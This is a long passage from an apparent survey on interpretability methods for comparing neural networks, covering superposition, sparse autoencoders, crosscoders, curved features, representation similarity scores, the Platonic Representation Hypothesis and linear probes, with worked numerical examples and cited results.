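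A network can also match another's outputs while its parts are organised in a way that makes it hard to change. Kumar and colleagues proposed in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that standard training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. A representation is fractured when the network encodes one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled when those pieces affect behaviours that ought to be independent.

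One experiment compared networks that draw the same image. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so a hidden neuron's activations across all positions also form a picture, which lets researchers see what that neuron contributes. Some of the networks came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and the others were trained by conventional gradient descent to reproduce the evolved images. Both kinds produced the same images, but the evolved networks built them from far more orderly parts.

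A one-dimensional picture can illustrate the difference. Suppose that brightness is 1 at the centre and falls steadily to 0 at a distance of 1 on either side. Two networks that draw it are

relu(1 − |x|) and relu(x + 1) − 2·relu(x) + relu(x − 1)

The two networks give the same output at every x. The network on the left computes the distance from the centre and uses it for both sides, so the symmetry of the picture comes from one component. If we change its constant from 1 to 2, the bright patch grows equally in both directions. The network on the right builds each bend in the brightness separately. If we change the constant in its first neuron from 1 to 2, the patch grows on its left side, but on its right side the brightness levels off at 1 and never returns to 0. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes representations like these, which are equivalent in observation but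 disagree under intervention.

The image experiment shows that the search method can affect a network's internal organisation even when the final output is the same. It is weaker evidence that networks produced by the same training method differ inside, because evolution and gradient descent are very different searches. It remains a hypothesis that large models are fractured in the same way and perform worse because of it.

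### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

All these cases involve small tasks or specially prepared networks. Harder tasks might leave less room for variety, an idea that Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call the contravariance principle. Any network that meets ten requirements also meets the first nine, so adding a requirement can never enlarge the set of solutions. For instance, networks A and B both return x for inputs of −1 or more, but also requiring the right answer below −1 rules out B. A model that has to continue almost any text must meet an enormous number of requirements. If only a few designs can meet them, and training finds only those that suit the architecture, two models with the same wide range of abilities probably work in much the same way.

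This requires the surviving networks to have only a similar organisation, not the same weights or neurons. But a smaller set of solutions is not necessarily more uniform. A limit on size could exclude network D and keep A, but no requirement on outputs could. The argument is therefore most convincing for networks that are barely large enough for their task, and Theiss and colleagues' objection about larger networks still applies to the rest.

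Modular addition gives the principle some support. Two algorithms that looked unrelated turned out to have much in common, and the choice between them mattered less than it first seemed. Networks can still differ widely in their components, however. Modulo 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies, which allow 3,654 different sets of three. A larger modulus means more sums to learn, but also more frequencies to choose from. The image experiment hardly tests the principle, because drawing one picture is a very undemanding task, and the principle predicts variety for such tasks.

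The Korean experiment is the hardest to reconcile with it. Predicting English text is a rich task even for a small model, and the students also had to match the oracle on Korean, yet their different histories still left a difference that mattered. This is partly because the KL divergence no longer changes a student's weights once its probabilities match the oracle's, so leftover structure can stay if it doesn't affect the outputs. The language experiment did include a penalty on large weights, which should slowly shrink such structure, but one pass through the data was not enough to remove the advantage.

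A defender of the principle could rightly reply that learning Korean quickly is also a behaviour, and that adding it to the requirements would separate the students. But a tester who only sets inputs and reads outputs cannot test for it, because doing so requires changing the weights. The same limit applies to a pruned or fine-tuned copy of a reference, which inherits most of its weights from the original and so may keep abilities that its outputs no longer show.

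## What is there to match when features are spread over many neurons?

To find out whether a component of the reference also exists in another network, an engineer has to be able to identify it in both. Neurons are easy to list, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes how convenient it would be if every neuron in an image classifier responded to only one thing, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. In practice, many neurons respond to several unrelated features, and many features involve several neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this observation to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. Matching neuron by neuron can therefore fail even when two networks encode exactly the same features.

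### Three features in two neurons

If a layer has more features than neurons, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature. The layer can still give each feature its own direction. With two neurons and three features, the directions can be 120° apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) uses the same triangle for the concepts "rock", "paper" and "scissors". The first neuron responds to all three features, and features 2 and 3 each use both neurons.

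If the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the hidden layer holds x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + x₃f₃. To recover a feature, the network takes the inner product of this vector with the feature's direction. Each direction has an inner product of 1 with itself and cos 120° = −0.5 with each of the others, so the readout for feature 1 is

x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

The last two terms are interference. In the toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced, a relu comes next and turns negative readouts into zero:

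| Active features (strength 1) | Readouts before relu | After relu |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The ReLU removes all the interference when one feature is active. When two are active, both readouts are half what they should be. When all three are active, their directions cancel, so the input looks the same as one with no active features. Superposition therefore works well only when features are rarely active together. If each of the three is independently active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on about 0.03%.

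Rotating the whole triangle by 30° doesn't change the inner products, so the outputs stay the same. The directions become (0.87, 0.5), (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1), so the first neuron no longer responds to feature 3. A rotation matches all three features perfectly, but no neuron in one network behaves like a neuron in the other.

### The same features with different neighbours

With more features, a rotation may not be enough. Five features in two neurons can form a pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates that when a feature and its neighbour are both active, the readout is 1.31 instead of 1. Adding a negative constant can remove this kind of interference when only one feature is active. If each direction has a squared length of 1.5 and the constant is −0.5, a single feature of strength 1 has a readout of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the relu sets every other readout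 to zero.

But any feature can sit at any corner of the pentagon. Suppose one network arranges the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and another in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. Their outputs are identical for every input with a single active feature of strength up to 1. But no linear map turns one hidden layer into the other, because the vectors for features 2 and 5 add up to a positive multiple of feature 1's vector in the first network and a negative multiple in the second.

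An output-only test can reveal this difference if its inputs include the rare combinations of features. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the first network returns 1.46 for each. The second returns zero for both, and 0.43 for feature 4, which is inactive.

Separately trained networks do vary like this. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the angles between the same pairs of features in ten small networks. With six features in two dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' angles was 0.18 when the features were uncorrelated in the data and 0.92 when correlations linked all of them. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) explains that correlations should matter because a network can arrange correlated features so that their interference strengthens the signal. Features of real text are strongly correlated,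 so language models may have less freedom in how they arrange features than the pentagon suggests. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, even the neat shapes may be "at least partly idiosyncratic" to small models.

### Finding the directions with a sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows in advance which directions a language model uses. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to find them in recorded activations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe its parts:

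1. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a code f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc). The code usually has many more entries, called latents, than the layer has neurons, and the function σ makes most of them zero.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec. Each latent has its own direction in W_dec, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their values.
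3. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f). The first term is the reconstruction error, and S(f) penalises codes with too much activity.

A common choice for S is the sum of the latents' values, known as an L1 penalty. TopK autoencoders don't need this penalty, because σ keeps only the k largest latents. For the triangle, a perfect autoencoder would have three latents with the directions f₁, f₂ and f₃, and it would encode (−0.5, 0.87) as (0, 1, 0).

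The collection of directions, called a dictionary, gives a new list of parts to compare. An engineer could train one dictionary on the reference and another on the second network, then look for matching latents. But a mismatch would be hard to interpret if two dictionaries trained on the same network also disagreed.

### How many latents recur?

Dictionaries trained on the same data often disagree by a lot. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors). They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7, or an angle of at most about 45°.

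In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three dictionaries on a smaller model. Both studies used the same threshold but compared only decoder directions.

| Study | Network | Latents | Where a match must appear | Share that recur |
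|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | Both of 2 other runs | 64% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | At least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 1 other run | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | 1 other run | 30% |

The stable share depends heavily on how researchers set up the autoencoder. When Lim and colleagues let 256 latents be active at once instead of 64, it fell from 64% to 3%. Gerasimov and colleagues got a stable share of up to 81% with an L1 penalty, but that dictionary explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for their main TopK version. More training helps only up to a point, since about 8% of the latents in their TopK dictionaries still reappeared in almost no other run after ten billion tokens.

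Good reconstruction also doesn't establish which features there are to match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary trained on five million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well, but only 2% of its latents had a strict match in the 500-million-token dictionary. For a dictionary trained on 50 million tokens, 29% did.

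Latents that don't recur can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose found one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. But a sensible description is weak evidence that a latent reflects something the network learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, and automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. Hardly any of those latents were stable, so recurrence distinguished the trained network from the random one much better than the description scores did.

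Recurring latents also affect the network's predictions more. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off some stable latents, then four times as many unstable ones, because the unstable ones are less active. Losing the stable latents damaged the predictions far more. A dictionary in which half the latents are unstable may therefore keep much more than half of its value for comparing networks.

### Splitting and combining

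The size of the dictionary is another arbitrary choice. Leask and colleagues cite an example in which one latent responded to text in base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents, for letters, digits and encoded text. If an engineer used the small dictionary for one network and the large one for the other, one part of the first network would appear to correspond to three parts of the second.

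Larger dictionaries can also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one needs to be active, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The larger dictionary then has a latent for "blue square" but none for "blue", even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

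Leask and colleagues inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and found that many reduced the reconstruction error, which meant the smaller dictionaries had missed something. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the dictionary with 768 had nothing similar. They also trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a large dictionary. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, Germany, words beginning with E, and a few other pieces. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is partial.

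"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" concludes that no dictionary size yields canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of indivisible features. The paper leaves open whether such a list exists. If it doesn't, anyone claiming that two networks have the same features needs to specify the dictionaries, much as anyone claiming that they share an algorithm has to specify the level of description.

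### Shared spaces

Individual latents may be the wrong thing to match. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from different runs, taken together, occupied much the same subspace (a flat region with fewer dimensions than the whole layer). Apparently each run divided that region differently. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features each had their own direction and 20 shared a plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. The experiment shows that shared planes are enough to cause instability, but not that they cause all of it in language models.

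Lim and colleagues cite work by Lan and others that found similar feature spaces in different language models, especially in the middle layers. Such comparisons have to match latents by what activates them, because directions in two networks aren't defined over the same neurons. This kind of matching seems to work within one network, where Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of matched latents on the same tokens, and practically none for the next-best candidates.

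Researchers also need to be careful about the random seed here. Paulo and Belrose learned that the dictionaries in one public collection all started from the same seed, and they suspect that this helped another team match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Subspaces are also a coarser standard than latents, because two networks could share a subspace for legal language without either having a separate feature for court citations.

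### One dictionary for two networks

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both networks, so there are no separate dictionaries to match afterwards. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), both models process the same text. Each model has its own encoder, and the crosscoder averages the encoders' outputs into a single sparse code. A separate decoder for each model then rebuilds that model's activations from the code, so the two models' layers can have different widths.

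After training, each latent has one direction in model A and one in model B. Researchers compare the lengths of the two directions. If A's direction accounts for nearly all of the combined length, they call the latent exclusive to A, and if the lengths are similar, they call it shared.

This test can go wrong when training uses an L1 penalty, which charges for the latent's activation times the combined length. Suppose that a latent's activation is 1, the best length without a penalty is 1 in a chat model and 0.3 in the base model it came from, and λ is 0.6. For the base model, training minimises

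(0.3 − d)² + 0.6d

The best length d is zero for the base model and 0.7 for the chat model, so the latent looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the same feature at 30% of the strength. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) calls this error "Complete Shrinkage".

The same study describes another artefact, "Latent Decoupling", in which a feature shared by both models appears as a separate latent for each. The L1 penalty does not prevent this, because it is the same for two separate latents with lengths of 1 as for one shared latent with a length of 1 in each model. Many of the 3,176 latents that seemed exclusive to a chat model were artefacts of these two kinds. Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK almost eliminated both. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs, so a duplicate takes a place that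 another latent could have had.

Even a corrected crosscoder could in principle join two different features. If model A represents thunder, model B represents lightning, and the two nearly always occur together in the text, one latent can help rebuild both models' activations. A shared latent is good evidence that something in each model varies with the same property of the input, but it doesn't show that the models use it in the same way. Crosscoders are sparse autoencoders, so their latents presumably depend on the random start too, and an engineer should repeat the training before relying on any one latent.

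### Features that form circles and curves

Some features don't have a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found the days of the week and the months arranged in circles, like the numbers in the modular-addition networks. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found curves and surfaces for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) recovered a spherical map of the night sky from most of the large open models it tested, which had roughly 100 billion parameters. The typical error for an object left out of the fitting was 12° to 21° at best.

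Curves offer another explanation for unstable dictionaries. For example, two dictionaries could each represent a circle with three latents, one with directions at 0°, 120° and 240° and the other at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either can rebuild every point on the circle with at most two active latents. But the closest directions between the two dictionaries are 60° apart, a similarity of 0.5, so no latents would count as shared under the usual threshold of 0.7. The dictionaries have only the circle and the plane that contains it in common. Bhalla and colleagues call this way of covering a shape "tiling", and found that real dictionaries usually mix it with latents that span the whole shape.

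*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) replaced each latent in a crosscoder with a block of several numbers, so that one block could hold a whole circle. In a test with artificial data, the crosscoder often put a feature that only A had into the same block as a different feature that only B had. This new problem arises because the two decoders can use different parts of a block, whereas an ordinary latent multiplies both decoder directions by the same number.

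A curved feature matches the reference if it has the same shape, with the same inputs at the same places. Shape alone isn't enough, because a circle of seven evenly spaced points, one for each day of the week, looks identical after a one-seventh turn that would match Monday with Tuesday. Researchers also have to decide whether the positions between the points are part of the feature. Bhalla and colleagues found that moving a representation gradually from Wednesday to Thursday changed the output probabilities smoothly, as if the model represented a continuous circle.

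Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this for weekdays in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In the same model, they moved representations in equal steps around a curve fitted through the seven days. At layer 28, near the output, the model's response changed fairly smoothly. At layer 2, it hardly changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. They also tested whether the gaps between days encode the time of day. Stating a time moved the representation at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were at least 44° apart. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large change in another direction shifted it by one to two hours.

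Their evidence favours seven separate states arranged in a circle, one for each day of the week, so matching two models' complete rings would partly mean matching curves that researchers had drawn between the points. This result may not apply to colour or temperature, because days of the week are naturally discrete. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how a language model counts the characters in a line of text, notes that a set of discrete features and a continuous curve can sometimes be equivalent descriptions.

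Models can also represent a concept with the same shape but use that shape differently. GPT-2 has circular representations of weekdays and months, but it does no better than a trivial guess when asked which day comes two days after Monday.

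## What do representation similarity scores establish?

Similarity scores compare whole layers, so they don't require a list of features. A researcher runs both networks on the same inputs, records each layer's activations in a table with one row per input and one column per neuron, and computes one number from the two tables. The rows have to correspond but the columns don't, so the researcher doesn't have to match neurons between the networks.

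One way to compare two layers without pairing their neurons is to measure, within each network, how similar the layer's activations are for each pair of inputs. A thousand inputs give a 1,000 × 1,000 table of similarities however many neurons the layer has, so the two networks' tables always have the same shape. The alternative is to search for the rotation, or the weighted sums of neurons, that brings the two layers' activations closest together.

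### Four scores

Let X and Y be the two tables of activations after subtracting each column's average, and let ‖X‖ be the square root of the sum of X's squared entries.

1. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that have the highest correlation, ρ₁. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many pairs as neurons in the narrower layer, m. The score is mean CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₘ)/m.
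2. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is ‖XᵀY‖²/(‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖). This is the cosine similarity between two long lists, which hold the inner product of every pair of inputs in each network.
3. Procrustes distance is the smallest possible value of ‖X/‖X‖ − (Y/‖Y‖)R‖, where R can be any rotation or reflection. Subtracting it from 1 gives a score that is 1 for identical layers.
4. Neighbour overlap is the average, over all inputs, of (inputs that are among the k nearest in both networks)/k.

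Suppose that a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates with a variance of 1, and that the second network stretches the first coordinate by 10, as the matrix Q = diag(10, 1) did in the linear network earlier. Per input, XᵀX is diag(1, 1), XᵀY is diag(10, 1) and YᵀY is diag(100, 1), so

linear CKA = (10² + 1²)/(√(1² + 1²)·√(100² + 1²)) = 101/(√2·√10,001) ≈ 0.71

Mean CCA is 1, because a correlation doesn't depend on the scale of either variable.

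| Score | Changes that never affect it | Value for the stretched pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling the layer | 0.71 |
| 1 − Procrustes distance | The same as for linear CKA | 0.33 |
| Neighbour overlap | Anything that preserves each input's k nearest neighbours | Depends on the inputs |

The stretch can also change neighbour overlap. Suppose three inputs are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The first input's nearest neighbour is the second, at a distance of 1. After the stretch, the second is 10 away and the third is nearest.

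All of these values are correct. The two layers match perfectly in the information a later linear layer could extract, but not in which inputs they represent as similar. Choosing a score therefore means choosing what counts as a match, and even the strictest of the four is too lenient for some purposes. For example, Network C's hidden layer is A's multiplied by 2, so all four scores are perfect, but C's layer doesn't work with A's output weights.

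CCA is also the most lenient score when one layer contains all of another's neurons. A's two neurons are both among D's four, so the mean CCA between the two layers is 1, although no linear map turns A's representation into D's. CCA also usually cannot distinguish layers that have more neurons than inputs. With 768 neurons and 500 inputs, some weighted sum of the neurons can usually reproduce any list of 500 numbers, so any two such layers match perfectly. Klabunde and colleagues cite Kornblith and others, who raised this objection and recommended scores that ignore only rotations and similar changes. The guarantee that a small logit distance gives a high mean CCA in the last layer also does not constrain distances between inputs.

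### Testing the scores on networks with known differences

A useful similarity score should be higher for two networks of the same kind than for two of different kinds. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested this on 35 vision models, all trained on the same collection of photographs. They grouped the models into families by architecture and training method, then calculated d′, the gap between the average score within families and the average score between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores.

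In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) asked whether networks with similar layers behave similarly. They compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets. They measured behaviour by training a linear classifier on each model's activations and comparing the classifiers' decisions and errors.

The table also includes two other scores. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the two networks' lists of dissimilarities between inputs, much as CKA compares inner products. Linear predictivity measures how well a linear map from one layer predicts each neuron in the other.

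| Score | Separation of families (d′), Wu and colleagues | Correlation with behaviour, Bo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.53 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 | 0.66 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 | 0.70 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 | 0.30 |
| CCA | 1.02 and 1.55 (two variants) | 0.22 |

The lenient scores did worst on both tests. In Bo and colleagues' data, CCA barely distinguished trained networks from untrained ones (d′ of 0.57, compared with 3.73 for Procrustes). Wu and colleagues suggest that the information a linear map can extract may be more alike across families than the geometry is. If so, CCA's low d′ reflects a real similarity.

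Separating families is also not quite the test an engineer needs, because a score could pass it by picking up a harmless feature of an architecture, such as one coordinate with an unusually large scale. It's also unclear whether a score should track behaviour. A score that did so perfectly would add nothing to an output-only test, and Bo and colleagues note that a departure from behaviour need not count against a measure, since networks can reach the same outputs in different ways. Even the best correlation, 0.70, leaves about half of the variation in behavioural similarity unexplained. *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* reports in its abstract that, among language models trained on an artificial language, those with similar representations did not always make similar predictions.

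A more direct test is to simulate data from a known model and see whether the score picks that model out of a group of candidates. Han and others tried this with linear CKA. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), linear CKA identified the true model reasonably well, but only under "unreasonably" idealised conditions.

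### How a few directions can decide the score

Linear CKA gives each direction in a layer a weight that grows with the square of its variance, so one high-variance direction can determine nearly all of the score. Suppose two networks each have a two-coordinate layer. They share the first coordinate, which has a standard deviation of 10, but their second coordinates are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. The linear CKA is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, while the mean CCA is 0.5. If the task depends only on the second coordinate, CKA is almost perfect even though the networks share nothing relevant to the task.

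Changing a single direction can also lower the score. In a layer with 100 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, multiplying one of them by 10 reduces the linear CKA with the original layer from 1 to 0.20, even though the other 99 haven't changed.

A single unusual input can have a similar effect. Two one-neuron layers whose activations are uncorrelated on 100 inputs, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, have a CKA of zero on those inputs. Adding one input for which both neurons have an activation of 100 raises the CKA to 0.98. CCA has the same weakness, since the correlation rises to 0.99. Neighbour overlap hardly changes, because the extra input is far from all the others and doesn't alter their nearest neighbours.

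Researchers can also reach the same result as these constructed cases by optimisation. Bo and colleagues cite work by Cloos and others, who adjusted artificial data until it scored highly against recordings of brain activity. The artificial data could score highly on CKA and linear predictivity even when it did not encode the variables that the task required.

### The same score with differently organised neurons

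In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, a workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed how a layer was organised and checked whether the usual scores changed. They trained 20 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, then 20 more with an extra penalty that pushed neurons with the same preferred digit to respond alike, so that the layer divided into groups of specialists. Both kinds of network were about 98.5% accurate.

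CKA averaged 0.976 both among the ordinary networks and between the ordinary and specialised ones. RSA and Procrustes did not distinguish the two kinds either, but Bertram and colleagues' own measure did. It treats each neuron as a point, places neurons close together if they respond to the same inputs, and compares the shapes of the two networks' clouds of points. The score was 0.958 among ordinary networks and 0.502 between ordinary and specialised ones. The specialised networks also used more separate pathways for different digits, and they classified 28% of heavily blurred images correctly, compared with 32% for the ordinary networks. Testing only the outputs on blurred images therefore revealed a difference that CKA, computed on ordinary digits, had missed.

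Some of this insensitivity follows from the definition of CKA. A rotation can turn ten specialised neurons into ten that each respond to a mixture of digits, and the CKA between the two versions is exactly 1. That score is correct if only the geometry matters, but it does not show that the components match. Neurons in the two networks can play very different roles at a CKA of 0.976.

Bertram and colleagues also asked how many neurons are needed for a high score. In recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons scored close to the maximum when compared with the whole population. For CKA and RSA, even a random choice of neurons was enough. Scores usually stayed high even when the sample came from a few clusters of similar neurons that did not represent the rest. One exception was the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which fell from 0.80 to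 0.20 in one dataset.

If 5% of the reference's neurons reproduce the geometry of its whole layer, a second network could score highly by having counterparts for those neurons alone. A high score would therefore be almost no evidence that the other 95% have counterparts.

### Do capable models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious claim based on these scores. It proposes that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. If only one representation were compatible with high ability, good outputs would be evidence of matching internals, and output-only tests would be much more informative.

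Their main experiment used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions, so a picture and its caption counted as the same input. The researchers calculated the neighbour overlap with k = 10 for every pair of layers and kept the highest value. More capable language models had a higher overlap with the vision models, but CKA showed only a weak trend.

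The overlap was small in absolute terms. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement for one vision model and one language model and got 0.135, meaning that on average about 1.35 of the ten neighbours were the same. Chance alone would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but the two models are far from sharing a representation.

### Recalibrating the scores against chance

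Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is width. For two unrelated layers of d neurons each, with independent random activations of equal variance, the expected linear CKA on n inputs is about

d/(n + d)

The chance level is 0.5 with 1,024 neurons and 1,024 inputs, and 0.89 with eight times as many neurons. Real layers have a lower chance level because they concentrate their variance in fewer directions. For neighbour overlap, the chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width, where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs. Depth also makes a high score by luck more likely, because deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

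Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that each picture had the wrong one, and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. They took a high percentile of the shuffled results as the new zero:

calibrated score = (raw score − threshold)/(1 − threshold), or zero if the raw score is below the threshold

Calibration turns a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 into 0.2. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. The study concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

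*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and disregards exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global score that disregards exact distances. It counts the links that two models share in their minimum spanning trees, each of which connects all the inputs with the least total length. This score also rose with model size after calibration. When shared links also had to have similar lengths, with a 10% difference reducing a link's weight to about 0.39, both the local and the global score fell to less than 40% of their original values. Stricter requirements flattened the trend with model size. On this evidence, models agree on which inputs belong together much more than on how far apart they are.

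Koepke and colleagues also argued that two models may share nearest neighbours only because the collection is small. Among 1,024 pictures, for example, the closest one to a car may be any other vehicle. With millions of pictures, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The overlap between the two models' 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million pairs. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection, and also when the comparison was between two vision models or two language models. Koepke and colleagues concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

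Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute parts of all three re-analyses:

- The fall in overlap is at least partly a change of scale. In a larger collection the ten nearest neighbours are much closer, so the same k asks a finer question.
- Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Such links made up about 88% of those that the vision and language models shared, so the supposedly global score mostly repeats a local one.
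- Calibrating the best result from many pairs of layers can remove a real trend in CKA. For one family of language models, calibration turned a rising trend with size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues calibrated a fixed layer instead, either in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its original direction.

A made-up example shows how the last problem can arise. Suppose the best-matching pair of layers has a CKA of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.1, while another pair, which matches no better than chance, has a threshold of 0.45. The best-matching pair scores 0.44 when calibrated on its own. If its CKA is instead calibrated as the maximum over all pairs, the threshold rises to at least 0.45 and the score falls to at most 0.09.

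Whether overall geometry converges is still open. For the newest language models, Koepke and colleagues found that similarity to vision models levels off as ability increases, whereas *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that it keeps rising if the captions are informative enough. Both found that vision and language models match each other far less closely than two models of the same kind do.

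Even if the original hypothesis were true, it would settle little about whether a particular network matches a reference. A trend across hundreds of pairs means that capable models are more alike on average, but a compressed or retrained copy might still be an exception. The engineer has to measure that pair and preferably compare the result with two baselines, the score for shuffled inputs and the score between independently trained copies of the reference. Bertram and colleagues' score of 0.976 is not strong evidence of a special match, because they showed that ordinary networks had the same score with one another.

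### Shared geometry that the network may not use

A high CKA or Procrustes score, well above the chance level, is good evidence that two layers arrange the test inputs similarly, but the similarity may not extend to other inputs. For example, every score between A and D is perfect on numbers below 1, but linear CKA is no longer perfect when the test includes larger numbers.

These scores do not establish whether the rest of the network uses the shared arrangement, because none of them depends on the weights after the layer. For example, the absolute-value network with A's hidden layer has perfect scores with A on all four measures, although the two networks give different outputs for every negative input.

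A low score is just as hard to interpret on its own, because rescaling D's cancelling pair of neurons changes D's CKA with A without changing any output. A researcher has to look at the two neurons' output weights or switch both neurons off to find out that together they contribute nothing to the answer.

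## What does a probe show about a component?

A similarity score compares two whole layers, but an engineer may care about one particular property. With the students trained on bird pictures, for instance, the question was whether their embeddings still contained the altered attribute, and the linear classifier that answered it was a probe. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probes to Alain and Bengio, who used them on image classifiers. Training one takes three steps:

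1. Run the network on inputs with a known property, such as sentences labelled true or false, and record a layer's activations h.
2. Keep the network's weights fixed and train a small model to predict the label from h. A linear probe computes w·h + b, and training adjusts only w and b.
3. Measure the probe's accuracy or ROC AUC on new inputs.

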